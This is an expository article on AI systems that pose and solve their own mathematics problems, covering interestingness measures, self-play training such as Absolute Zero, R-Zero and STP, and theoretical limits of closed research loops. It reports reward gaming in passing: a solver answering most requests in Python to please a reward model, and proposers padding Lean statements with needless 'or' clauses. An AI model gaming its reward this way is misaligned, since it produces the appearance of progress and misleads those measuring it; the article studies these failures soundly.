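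Most inequalities that survive such a test are dull, so Graffiti needed filters. In the 1990s Fajtlowicz added the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a conjecture only if it gives a sharper bound than all existing conjectures for at least one graph. Suppose the program has already conjectured that x is at least y. It will reject the conjecture that x is at least y − 1, because that bound is weaker for every graph. If some graph has x = 10 and y = 6, a different formula that gives a lower bound of 8 for that graph will pass.

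The filter is a good measure of usefulness that needs no proof and no model of human taste. But once the conjectures give the exact value for every graph in the database, no new conjecture can pass until someone adds a graph or a new quantity. In the original program, people chose both. A recent descendant, Graffiti³, adds graphs itself, choosing ones that might refute a conjecture.

Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, scored concepts and conjectures for novelty, surprise, applicability and comprehensibility. It built new concepts from old ones with a small set of production rules, such as fixing a variable or counting the solutions of a condition. HR produced the refactorable numbers, each of which is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Two mathematicians had defined the same numbers a few years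 earlier, which suggests that HR's scores could pick out something a mathematician would study.

### Learning what is interesting

Colton chose HR's measures by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested whether a computer could find better ones. Their environment, FERMAT, generates definitions and conjectures with production rules like HR's and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover. The score for each 60-second run was the number of items the program rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in an introductory number theory textbook.

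To find a measure of interestingness, they had a language model write small scoring programs, test them in FERMAT and rewrite the best ones. Their method, EvoAbstract, also collects useful pieces of the successful programs for reuse. The table shows the average number of items found from two starting points. One contained only zero, equality and the operation of adding 1, and the other included multiplication and divisibility.

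| How the program chose concepts | From zero and adding 1 | From basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Comprehensibility (fewest construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| HR's measures with equal weights | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Best of 64 measures written by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Evolved measures | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved measures with reuse (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 |

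Choosing concepts by novelty worked about as well as choosing at random. HR's best measure ranked concepts higher if they took few steps to build, which works for elementary number theory but will not lead to anything deep. Evolved measures did much better when starting from basic arithmetic, but their 24 items were still only 13% of the list.

The programs found powers and prime numbers and then stalled. Some of the best measures rated equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. By the time a program reached the primes, it had so many other concepts that it was unlikely to do anything useful with the primes. Reusing pieces of code helped at first, but when programs began from the simpler starting point, it later made the new measures too similar to one another.

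A more basic limit is that Tsoukalas and colleagues rewarded a measure for leading to things already in a textbook. This is a sensible test, but a measure that leads to the prime numbers might be no use for choosing among questions that no one has thought of.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a system, Minimo, that does not need a human list. Minimo starts from axioms alone and learns, through a kind of learnability reward, to pose conjectures that are difficult but still possible for its current prover to prove. As the prover improves, the conjectures have to get harder. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, Minimo has discovered and proved theorems in arithmetic and other elementary topics. However, it cannot introduce new definitions, and how hard a statement is to prove depends as much on the prover as on the statement.

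Another way is to test whether the results help anyone else. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that started with three axioms of propositional logic (the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not") and one rule for combining them. Whenever a search reached a theorem, even by accident, the agent added it to its goals and learned from the steps that led there. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems.

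Ota and colleagues then kept 38 of these as lemmas. They dropped any theorem that was a special case of another and gave priority to those the agent had trouble proving again. If the agent had tried a theorem n times and succeeded m times, they estimated its chance of success as (m + 1)/(n + 2), so a theorem with one success in eight attempts scored 0.2. A lemma with a low score could save a lot of work.

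The discovered theorems covered 30% of a set of 30 problems derived from a logic textbook. GPT-5 at its highest setting solved about 23% without help and did better when given the agent's lemmas. One helpful lemma was the familiar rule that a contradiction implies anything. Another had no obvious use to a human reader, but one of GPT-5's proofs required both. This is good evidence that the agent found results that are useful to another solver. But the experiment covered only propositional logic, and each search lasted at most seven steps.

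Gangloff instead studied which theorems people choose to highlight. Contributors to Mathlib list the main results at the top of many files, and these lists gave 3,205 theorems. Gangloff tested how often different measures ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield. Random guessing would be right half the time. The ratio of proof length to statement length was right 69% of the time, and a combination of features available as soon as someone proves the theorem was right 78% of the time. Adding a language model's rating raised this to 81%.

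The combined score is higher for new results whose proofs are long compared with their statements and build on many layers of earlier results from several subfields. Counting how often later proofs used a theorem added nothing. For definitions, later use was the best predictor, but a definition's form gave little indication of how much it would be used. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it makes possible.

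Much of human taste is predictable, which is encouraging for premise 1, but a research loop would use the score differently. Gangloff applied it to theorems that people had already decided to write down. A system rewarded for high scores could pad its proofs or bring in subfields it didn't need. The score was also poor at distinguishing a real theorem from dull variants of it. Without clues from the surrounding text, it ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance, and this small advantage disappeared with unfamiliar kinds of variants. A proposer constantly has to choose between a worthwhile problem and a dull variant, for instance between the general stamp problem and the one about 11 and 14 cents.

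### Where the drive would come from

A language model has no drive to ask anything and does nothing without a prompt. Hughes and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of text is unlikely to produce endless discovery, because a system has to keep adapting to what it has already found.

A research loop doesn't need a curious model. The program that runs the loop prompts the model to propose a problem at the start and again after every attempt. Training can then make the model more likely to propose the kinds of problems that earned a reward. Whether a system sets its own problems is thus a design choice, since the same model would never pose a research problem if a company used it only to answer customers' emails.

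The loop can work even without a numerical reward, as it did for Ota and colleagues. Their program picked a goal at random from the theorems found so far and trained the agent on every proof it happened to find, which was enough to keep the loop going. A reward matters more for the quality of the questions than for whether the system asks any.

The designer still has to decide what to reward, and Barkeshli and colleagues say that nobody knows the right objective for mathematical discovery. One of their suggestions does not require measuring how interesting a problem is. The designer picks a broad class of problems, such as finding the whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and keeps drawing new equations at random. The system earns a reward for solving an equation or for showing that it is intrinsically hard to solve.

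In the toy model, a general method that solved 4,000 of these equations would count as much as 4,000 easy answers, and nobody would have to judge its value. The system would therefore have a reason to look for theorems and definitions that apply to many equations. It would choose those subproblems itself, although people would have chosen the field. It would have little reason to study anything the random draws rarely produced.

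Barkeshli and colleagues think the real test is whether a system keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. As far as they knew in April 2026, no system had passed it.

### Novel and learnable for whom?

Hughes and colleagues call this property open-endedness, and say a system has it when its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. This definition excludes the noisy TV. Static stops being novel once the viewer has learned that it is random. Constantly switching to random new channels may keep the picture novel, but not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

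AlphaGo, which plays Go, met the definition of open-endedness within that one game. During training it found strategies that surprised and beat experts. People improved by studying its games, and AlphaGo then found new strategies that beat them again. Other systems are open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion tasks in a simulated world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

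The observer decides what is worth predicting, so the definition doesn't measure value by itself. It does show that "producing knowledge" in premise 1 is ambiguous. If the reward depends on what the system learns, the system can keep earning it after people can no longer follow the results. If it depends on what people learn, results that nobody can follow earn no reward, and the last clause of the conclusion becomes much less likely. People also forget things, and someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will find the next calculus article harder, however good the earlier ones were.

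This changes the choice in the toy model. Suppose people can follow only one in ten of the answers to hard questions, and the system earns nothing for the rest. The yield of a hard question falls from 2 to 0.2, and the system goes back to easy ones. Now suppose the system could make any hard answer understandable by using another 500 units to explain it. It would need to explain only its successes, which come once in 20 attempts, so the average attempt would use 125 units instead of 100. The yield would be 0.05 × 4,000 ÷ 125 = 1.6, and the system would do best by asking hard questions and explaining the answers.

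People could not read every answer from a fast system, so someone would probably have to automate the observer too. Hughes and colleagues suggest that part of the system, which could be a language model, act as a proxy for the human observer. The system would then be rewarded for whatever was novel and learnable to the proxy, including explanations that taught people nothing.

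## How do present systems generate and solve their own problems?

Present systems generate and solve their own problems through self-play, training on tasks they write themselves. Most reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, because those are the tasks the solver can learn from. This training has made small models considerably better at school mathematics and programming, but in most runs they stop improving after a while. The tasks are still exercises, and hardly any of the systems try to measure whether a question is worth answering.

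### One round of self-play

In *Absolute Zero*, every task is about a short Python program. For example, the proposer might write a program that takes two stamp values and returns the largest amount that stamps of those values can't add up to.

1. The proposer receives a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It writes the program and an input, say 5 and 8.
2. Python runs the program and gets 27. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a package that could do damage, or gives different outputs when run twice on the same input.
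3. The system hides the output, the input or the program, and gives the rest of the task to the solver.
4. The solver makes several attempts, and Python marks each one.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns one that depends on the share of attempts that succeeded. Training on these rewards then adjusts the model, which plays both roles, and the next round begins.

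When the system hides the input, a task can have several right answers. If the solver must find two stamp values for which the result is 11, it can answer 3 and 7 or 4 and 5. Python therefore runs the program on the solver's values and checks only the result. When the system hides the program, the solver gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and Python tests the solver's program on the other half.

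The only example task people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model could have started without it. But the model, Qwen2.5, had already learned from a huge amount of human text. The "zero" in these systems' names refers only to the tasks they train on afterwards.

### Why the solver has to fail sometimes

Many of these systems use group-relative training, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, define the advantage of an answer as

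`advantage = reward − average reward for all answers to the same question`

Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The task teaches the solver nothing. A task that it fails eight times teaches it nothing either, since 0 − 0 is also 0. (*Absolute Zero* is a partial exception, because it takes the average over all tasks of the same kind.)

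A learnability reward gives the proposer credit for tasks whose solve rate, p, is between 0 and 1. *Absolute Zero* gives a reward of 1 − p, but nothing if p is exactly 0 or 1. R-Zero, a system by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), gives 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

| Solve rate p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero's reward | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

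R-Zero rewards its proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. This choice makes sense because those tasks push the solver most strongly, as roughly measured by the average squared advantage. That measure equals p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, so it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

Absolute Zero's reward favours hard tasks over nearly impossible ones. A task with p = 0.001 would earn 0.999 if p were known exactly, but the system estimates p from a handful of attempts. On such a task they would almost certainly all fail, and the task would then earn nothing. With eight attempts, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 0.26 and falls to 0.07 when p is 0.01.

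### Seven systems

**R-Zero** starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turns. Its tasks are mathematical questions in ordinary language, which Python can't check, so the solver answers each question ten times and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer writes 8,000 questions per round, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. When Huang and colleagues had a single model do both jobs, its score peaked after one round.

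In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems. A majority vote again decides which answers are right, except in programming, where the proposer also writes five unit tests that each check a program's output for one input. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the tests.

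**Language Self-Play**, by Kuba and colleagues, covers requests that have no single right answer. A reward model, trained to score responses, checks the solver's answers. The proposer's basic reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so it is highest for the requests that the solver handles worst. Unlike a learnability reward, it keeps rising as the task approaches the impossible.

Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), by Dong and Ma (2025), works in formal mathematics. The proposer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related statement. The solver tries to prove the statement, and Lean checks the attempts. STP trains the proposer on a statement only if at least one attempt succeeds but no more than a quarter do. The proof must also use the lemma, and the statement must pass a filter for elegance.

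Self-play helped here because the existing problems were too hard to learn from. In one experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, the solver generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of the statements the proposer wrote.

**AlphaProof**, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, solved three of the four Olympiad problems that Google's combined system solved in 2024. Its general training had used about 80 million problems. For a hard problem, it also generates a large set of variants and trains on them together with the original, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For the stamp rule, a variant might fix one of the values at 3 cents or require only an upper bound. This is degree 2 on the scale of independence, because the system invents its own problems only to solve one that people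 gave it.

The most radical design, in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), starts without a language model. All the adjustable numbers in its two models, a proposer and a solver, are initially random. The proposer writes programs in a tiny language that can express any computation. Each program produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it.

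Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can become arbitrarily hard just by mixing in random bytes. This is the noisy TV problem again. They replaced difficulty with a measure of learning progress. It compares the change that a new sequence would make to the solver with the change that the solver has undergone since halfway through the run so far:

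`reward = |⟨gradient on the new sequence, weighted recent change in the solver⟩|`

The gradient is the direction in which training on the sequence would push the solver's parameters, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two changes line up. A sequence that the solver has mastered receives little reward because it produces almost no gradient. Random bytes also receive little reward, because the large gradient they produce points in directions that have little to do with what the solver has been learning.

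| System | Starting model | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python | Mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and coding from 56.6 to 61.6 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | Majority of ten answers | Mathematics average rose from 49.2 to 54.7 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Majority vote | Three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%, and linear equations from 44% to 60% |
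| Self-Questioning Language Models | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | The proposer's unit tests | Codeforces programming problems rose from 32% to 39% |
| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Reward model | Won 40.6% of comparisons with the starting model |
| STP | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | Lean | Proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook problems, against an earlier best of 13.2% |
| AlphaProof | Prover trained on 80 million problems | Lean | Solved three Olympiad problems, including the hardest |
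| Self-Play Pretraining | Random numbers | Running the program | Predicted text, images and speech better as computing increased |

Absolute Zero gained an average of 15.2 points in mathematics, which is surprising because it trained only on questions about programs. Models trained on programming tasks written by people gained just 0.65 points on average. Larger models also gained more from Absolute Zero's method. The average gain across coding and mathematics was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

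Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the solver for the format of its answers, that alone raised the score on linear equations from 44% to 55%, more than two-thirds of the improvement from self-play. In multiplication, it accounted for less than a quarter of the improvement. Language Self-Play's 40.6% should be compared with 33%, since a model playing against itself would win, tie and lose equally often. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests reached 40.9%, so self-play made up for the missing data but did no better than training with it. When Kuba and colleagues applied self-play after the ordinary training, the figure rose to 43.1%.

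Self-Play Pretraining is the cleanest test of whether a system can learn from tasks that people did not supply. Neither its proposer nor its solver trained on natural data, yet the solver's prediction error on such data fell in a regular way as computing increased. Training on programs sampled from the same language without a trained proposer reduced the error much more slowly, so the choice of tasks mattered. People still influenced the training to some extent, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on web text and DNA. The solver learned general patterns, such as copying and repetition, but had no way to learn facts about the world.

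### Majority votes get worse as tasks get harder

R-Zero's proposer learned to write harder questions. Huang and colleagues took the solver from the end of the first round and gave it 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. It got 59% of the first-round questions right and 47% of the third-round questions, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference.

The solver's majority answers became less reliable at the same time. They agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Judged by GPT-4o, more than a third of the answers the solver was learning to give by the third round were therefore wrong. Agreement with Gemini, measured separately, fell from 71% in the first round to 42% in the fourth. Both reference models can make mistakes, but agreement declined with each of them.

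A vote can't correct an error that most of the attempts share. If six of ten attempts wrongly rule out using zero stamps of one kind, the four correct attempts receive no reward and training makes the mistake more common. The attempts then agree more often, which looks like progress. Chen and colleagues considered having the proposer supply the answer instead, but saw no reason to trust the proposer more than the solver, since both are usually the same model.

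Wrong answers are not the only reason that R-Zero stops improving. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when about 71% of its majority answers were right. A model with 4 billion parameters was still improving at 49% and declined only in the fourth round. If errors alone caused the decline, we would expect both models to start declining at roughly the same error rate.

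*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that giving the proposer access to true answers made training collapse faster if the solver was still rewarded for giving consistent answers. The proposer then supplied clean tasks, and training on these was the fastest way for the solver to learn consistent but wrong answers.

### The proposer repeats itself

Rewarding a proposer for one kind of question encourages it to write more of the same kind. To discourage this, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by how many words and phrases they share, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 32 of 128 questions form one group, a reward of 1 falls to 0.75. Removing this penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8.

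However, *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured two gaps in the penalty. It compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat a topic from an earlier batch without penalty. It also compares only wording, so it can miss two puzzles that reduce to the same pair of equations, such as one about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of cars and bicycles. During training, the penalty fell steadily while repetition rose, both within and between rounds. After about three rounds, R-Zero's scores typically levelled off or fell back towards those of its starting model.

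*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise found that proposers stagnate early and that standard measures of wording miss it.

Li and colleagues address this by keeping a memory of every usable question from earlier rounds. A separate model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so that a problem looks similar whether it is about chickens or cars. The proposer loses reward if a new program is too similar to any one in the memory, or to the memory as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

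With these changes, the 4-billion model was still improving in the fifth round, when it averaged 52.6. R-Diverse kept R-Zero's majority vote, so the improvement came from more varied questions and practice on old ones rather than from a more reliable checker. This is further evidence that wrong answers caused only part of R-Zero's trouble.

A formal checker such as Lean doesn't prevent repetition, because it will accept the same theorem repeatedly. STP removes duplicates from the theorems and lemmas it gives the proposer and drops some lemmas that appear too often. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that its conjectures tend to cluster around particular topics despite varied starting points.

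### Tasks that are hard for bad reasons

A learnability reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, whatever the reason. Consider the question "In how many ways can 3-cent and 5-cent stamps make 8 cents?" The answer is 1 if only the combination matters and 2 if the order on the envelope counts. In ten attempts, a solver that knows both facts might answer 1 five times and 2 five times. This question would earn the highest possible reward under R-Zero's formula, even though the solver's answers differ only because the question is ambiguous.

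R-Zero's filter removes some ambiguous questions by discarding those with very low agreement, which Huang and colleagues point out is often a sign of ambiguity. But a question with exactly two readings passes easily if the ten votes split evenly between them, because five out of ten is in the middle of the range the filter keeps.

Unit tests have a similar weakness. Suppose the proposer writes five tests and gets one wrong. A correct program will pass only four, so the proposer receives its full reward for setting a moderately difficult task, and the solver loses a fifth of its reward even though its program is correct.

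In Language Self-Play, the proposer was at first rewarded only for the difficulty of its requests. After 500 rounds of training, it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for instructions to build a submarine that could reach 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language, with its compiler, in under 1,000 characters. In some experiments, the exchange eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to score well by answering most requests in Python, even when they did not ask for code. Adding a seven-point score for clear requests and helpful answers allowed training to continue.

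Every Lean statement has an exact meaning, though perhaps not the one its author intended, so formal mathematics rules out vague problems but not ugly ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play in Lean for much longer than earlier work and examined what the proposer wrote. When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, more than 80% of its statements eventually had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with under 10% of the problems people had collected, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

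Joining claims with "or" can make a statement harder to prove without making it more interesting. For example, "3-cent and 5-cent stamps can't make 23 cents, or they can't make 19 cents, or they can't make 7 cents" is true only because of its last part. The solver has to work out which part to prove, and the proposer can always add another false one. Bailey and colleagues found that after this change, the solver had far more solvable problems to train on but did worse on the problems it was supposed to be preparing for.

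The table lists which of these failures each checker can prevent by itself.

| Checker | Wrong answers | Vague tasks | Repeated tasks | Needlessly complicated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | Some | No | No |
| Reward model | No | Some | No | Some |
| The proposer's unit tests | Only if the tests are right | Some | No | No |
| Running the program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lean | Yes | Yes | No | No |

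No checker in the table prevents repetition, because each one checks a single task at a time, and preventing repetition takes some kind of memory. Programs and Lean proofs avoid most of the other difficulties, but only a judgment about the question itself can remove needless complications.

### Making self-play last longer

Bailey and colleagues added such a judgment. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with a fixed list of 3,323 Lean problems. For each one that the solver has not yet solved, the proposer writes a simpler related problem. The solver makes eight attempts at every problem on the list and every new one. A third copy of the model, the guide, then scores each new problem for how relevant it is to the original and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is

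`reward = difficulty score × guide's score`

The difficulty score is 1 − p, but it is zero for problems that the solver never solved and for the easiest 30% of the batch. The two scores are multiplied, so a problem has to do reasonably well on both, and a very hard but pointless problem scores close to zero.

With the guide, the share of "or" statements stayed close to that of the original list. Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the problems it would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that they advise caution about any gap below 1.1 points. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is stronger, because self-play's estimated limit was 7% higher and it solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved.

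Their most eye-catching result is that a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the problems than a related one with 671 billion. But the large model had four attempts per problem, while the small one had made about 6.3 million attempts in training on the same problems, or around 1,900 per problem. So the result shows the value of long practice on particular problems, but not that the small model is better at mathematics.

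They also took the method apart to find out what mattered.

- **Without a target problem**, the proposer wrote plenty of suitably difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training. Difficulty alone was useless.
- **With a frozen proposer**, which is how AlphaProof generates its variants, the solver soon mastered everything that the proposer tended to write. The supply of useful problems dried up, and the result was worse than with a trained proposer, even one without a guide.
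- **With a different training rule for the solver**, self-play brought no benefit. The solver became so set in its ways that it gave nearly the same answer every time. Almost every problem then had a solve rate of 0 or 1, which earned the proposer nothing and left it unable to learn.

The last finding explains much of why self-play is fragile. A learnability reward depends on the solver sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing at the same task, but training tends to make the solver more consistent. This consistency can stop the proposer from learning while the solver still has much to learn.

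*Survive or Collapse* disagrees with the emphasis on rewards, arguing that stability depends mainly on which tasks the system admits to training and that no adjustment of the reward can make up for admitting bad ones. R-Zero's results give some support to both views. Removing its filter lowered scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning, while removing the penalty for repetition lowered them by 3.3 and 2.4. However, those runs lasted only three rounds, and filtering might matter more in a longer one.

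*J-Zero* (2026) tries to improve on the majority vote by replacing it with a judge trained alongside the proposer and solver. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies the conditions under which proposing and proving theorems can expand the set of theorems a prover can prove. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a loop has learned all it can from its own tasks, further training amounts to a model imitating itself.

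### How far these tasks are from research questions

The problems that present systems set for themselves are very far from research problems. Chen and colleagues' proposer started with 563 + 247 − 189 and had reached 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by the twentieth training step. R-Zero prompts its proposer to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The problems that guided Bailey and colleagues' proposer range from primary school to undergraduate level.

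In several of these systems, the answer is already known. When the solver in Absolute Zero has to predict a program's output, Python has already calculated it. Working it out trains the solver but produces no new knowledge. STP comes closer to research, because its proposer writes theorems without first establishing whether they can be proved. However, Dong and Ma treat these theorems as practice and judge the system by how many existing problems it can solve afterwards.

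The reward also steers the proposer away from research problems. Suppose a system could solve an important open problem once in every hundred attempts, which would be an excellent rate. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99^8, or 92%, and the proposer would then receive no reward for posing the problem. If an attempt did succeed, the proposer would receive no more than it would for a trivial problem with the same solve rate. Premise 3, that harder questions bring more reward, therefore holds in these systems only up to the limit of what the solver can already do.

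The best argument for self-play is that it can extend the limit of what the solver can do. Dong and Ma argue that a model can't learn to solve open problems by training on graduate exercises alone, and that there are too few open problems to train on directly. A proposer could fill the gap with problems of intermediate difficulty. Bailey and colleagues' system solved problems after ordinary training had failed on them, which is evidence that this works on a small scale. As the solver got closer to solving a problem on the list, more of the simpler versions of that problem became useful for training, as one would expect if they were real stepping stones.

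But people had supplied both the goal and the criteria for a good problem. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after reading the proposer's output from a long trial run, and told the guide to give lower scores to problems with the faults they had found. The guide did not learn during the experiments. They expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the solver improves. They also expect larger models to write better problems, but have not tested this. Apart from AlphaProof, the self-play systems described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the experiments involved the models that solved open problems in 2026.

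## Can a closed loop find out anything new?

A closed loop is a research loop that receives nothing from outside once it has started. It can discover new mathematics but not new facts about nature. Mathematics has an endless supply of hard problems, and with unlimited time a closed loop could prove every statement that has a proof. In practice, it has to find good proofs with limited time and computing power, and learn from its own output without getting worse.

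### Hard problems cannot run out

The argument compares the length of a statement with the length of its shortest proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". A statement is provable if some proof ends with it.

Suppose there were a formula L(n) that a computer could evaluate, and that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most L(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable:

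1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate L(n).
2. Write out every string of up to L(n) symbols. There are only finitely many.
3. Check whether any of these strings is a proof of the statement.
4. If one is, answer yes. If none is, answer no, because a provable statement would have had a proof among them.

The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but would always finish with the right answer. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Their result applies to any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise, so the formula L(n) cannot exist. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) makes the same point in one sentence.

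So for any formula a computer can evaluate (such as 2^n or 2^(2^n), where n is the statement's length), some provable statement has a shortest proof longer than the formula's value. There must be infinitely many such statements. If there were finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table and add their proof lengths to the formula to get a bound that worked for every provable statement.

A bound on proof length does exist for each n, because there are only finitely many statements of that length. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) describes one. A program that searches for the shortest proof of a statement is only slightly longer than the statement. If it finds the proof, outputs it and stops, the proof can't be longer than the longest output of any program of the same size that eventually stops. The Busy Beaver function gives this maximum, but no program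 can calculate it for every size.

The mathematician Harvey Friedman found some fairly natural examples of short statements that have only very long proofs in a given set of axioms. One concerns trees, which are networks without closed loops. It says that for some n, any list of n trees in which the kth has at most k + 10 points must contain a tree that fits inside a later one. In Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers, the shortest proof of this statement has at least as many symbols as the thousandth number after the 1 in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. The sixth number in this sequence already has 19,729 digits.

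The same statement has a short proof from stronger axioms, so a loop could make some hard problems easy by adopting new axioms. The argument about L(n) would then apply to the new theory, and even the shortest proofs of other short statements would be enormous. A proof assistant's kernel also can't check whether a new axiom is true.

A hard problem isn't necessarily interesting, and a proposer can't always tell whether it can be solved at all. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some true statements about the counting numbers have no proof from a given set of axioms. If a search for a proof has failed for a year, the proof might be one line longer than anything tried so far, or it might not exist.

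### Listing every proof

A program can find proofs without L(n). It can write out every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, and keep those that are proofs. Lacerda calls this search a "theorem pump". The search reaches every provable statement after a finite time, so a closed loop could in principle find any of them.

Checking every string would take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 strings of length 20. A computer that had checked 10^18 strings a second since the Big Bang would have finished those but would still be working on length 21. The Lean statement that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can't make 7 cents uses 16 symbols without its spaces, so a 20-symbol string would have only four left for the proof.

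Real provers find much longer proofs because they try promising steps first and reuse lemmas. So whether premise 4 holds depends on how well a system can guess where to search and which results to keep, and it has to base those guesses on what it has learned.

### Can computing create information?

An objection from information theory says that a closed loop cannot learn anything. Let W be some source, such as the world, let X be data collected from it, and let Y be anything computed from X. The data-processing inequality says

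`I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)`

where I measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a number plate ends in 3 or 8, no software can recover the digit from that photograph. A model that trains on its own output is likewise only reprocessing the data it started with. Random choices don't help either. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness inside the procedure can improve exploration, but it adds no information about the source unless something connects it to the source.

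A similar theorem applies when there is no outside source. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. For any program f, K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, so a short program can't turn a simple input into an output with no short description.

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only from the rules and games against itself, and became better at it than any person. The rules and the training method fit into a short program. Oddly, the theorem implies that the trained network contains hardly more information than that program, because anyone could run the program to reproduce the network.

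Finzi, Qiu and colleagues reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from AlphaZero, since it could work out the best move from the rules at once. Everyone else is better off with the trained network than with the rules, because the network contains the results of thousands of hours of computing. Similarly, a theorem's truth follows from the axioms, but someone who has the axioms still learns something from the proof.

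Epiplexity is Finzi and colleagues' measure of how much structure a reasoner with limited computing can learn from data. Like compression progress, it uses a two-part description, but it allows only models that run within T steps:

`P* = the program P that makes |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)) as small as possible`

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data X. The epiplexity is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term measures what still looks random to a reasoner with that much computing power.

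Finding the best program is impractical, so researchers train neural networks on the data and plot the prediction error over the course of training. The area between this curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of the epiplexity. The area is small for pure static, because the error never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the error falls almost at once.

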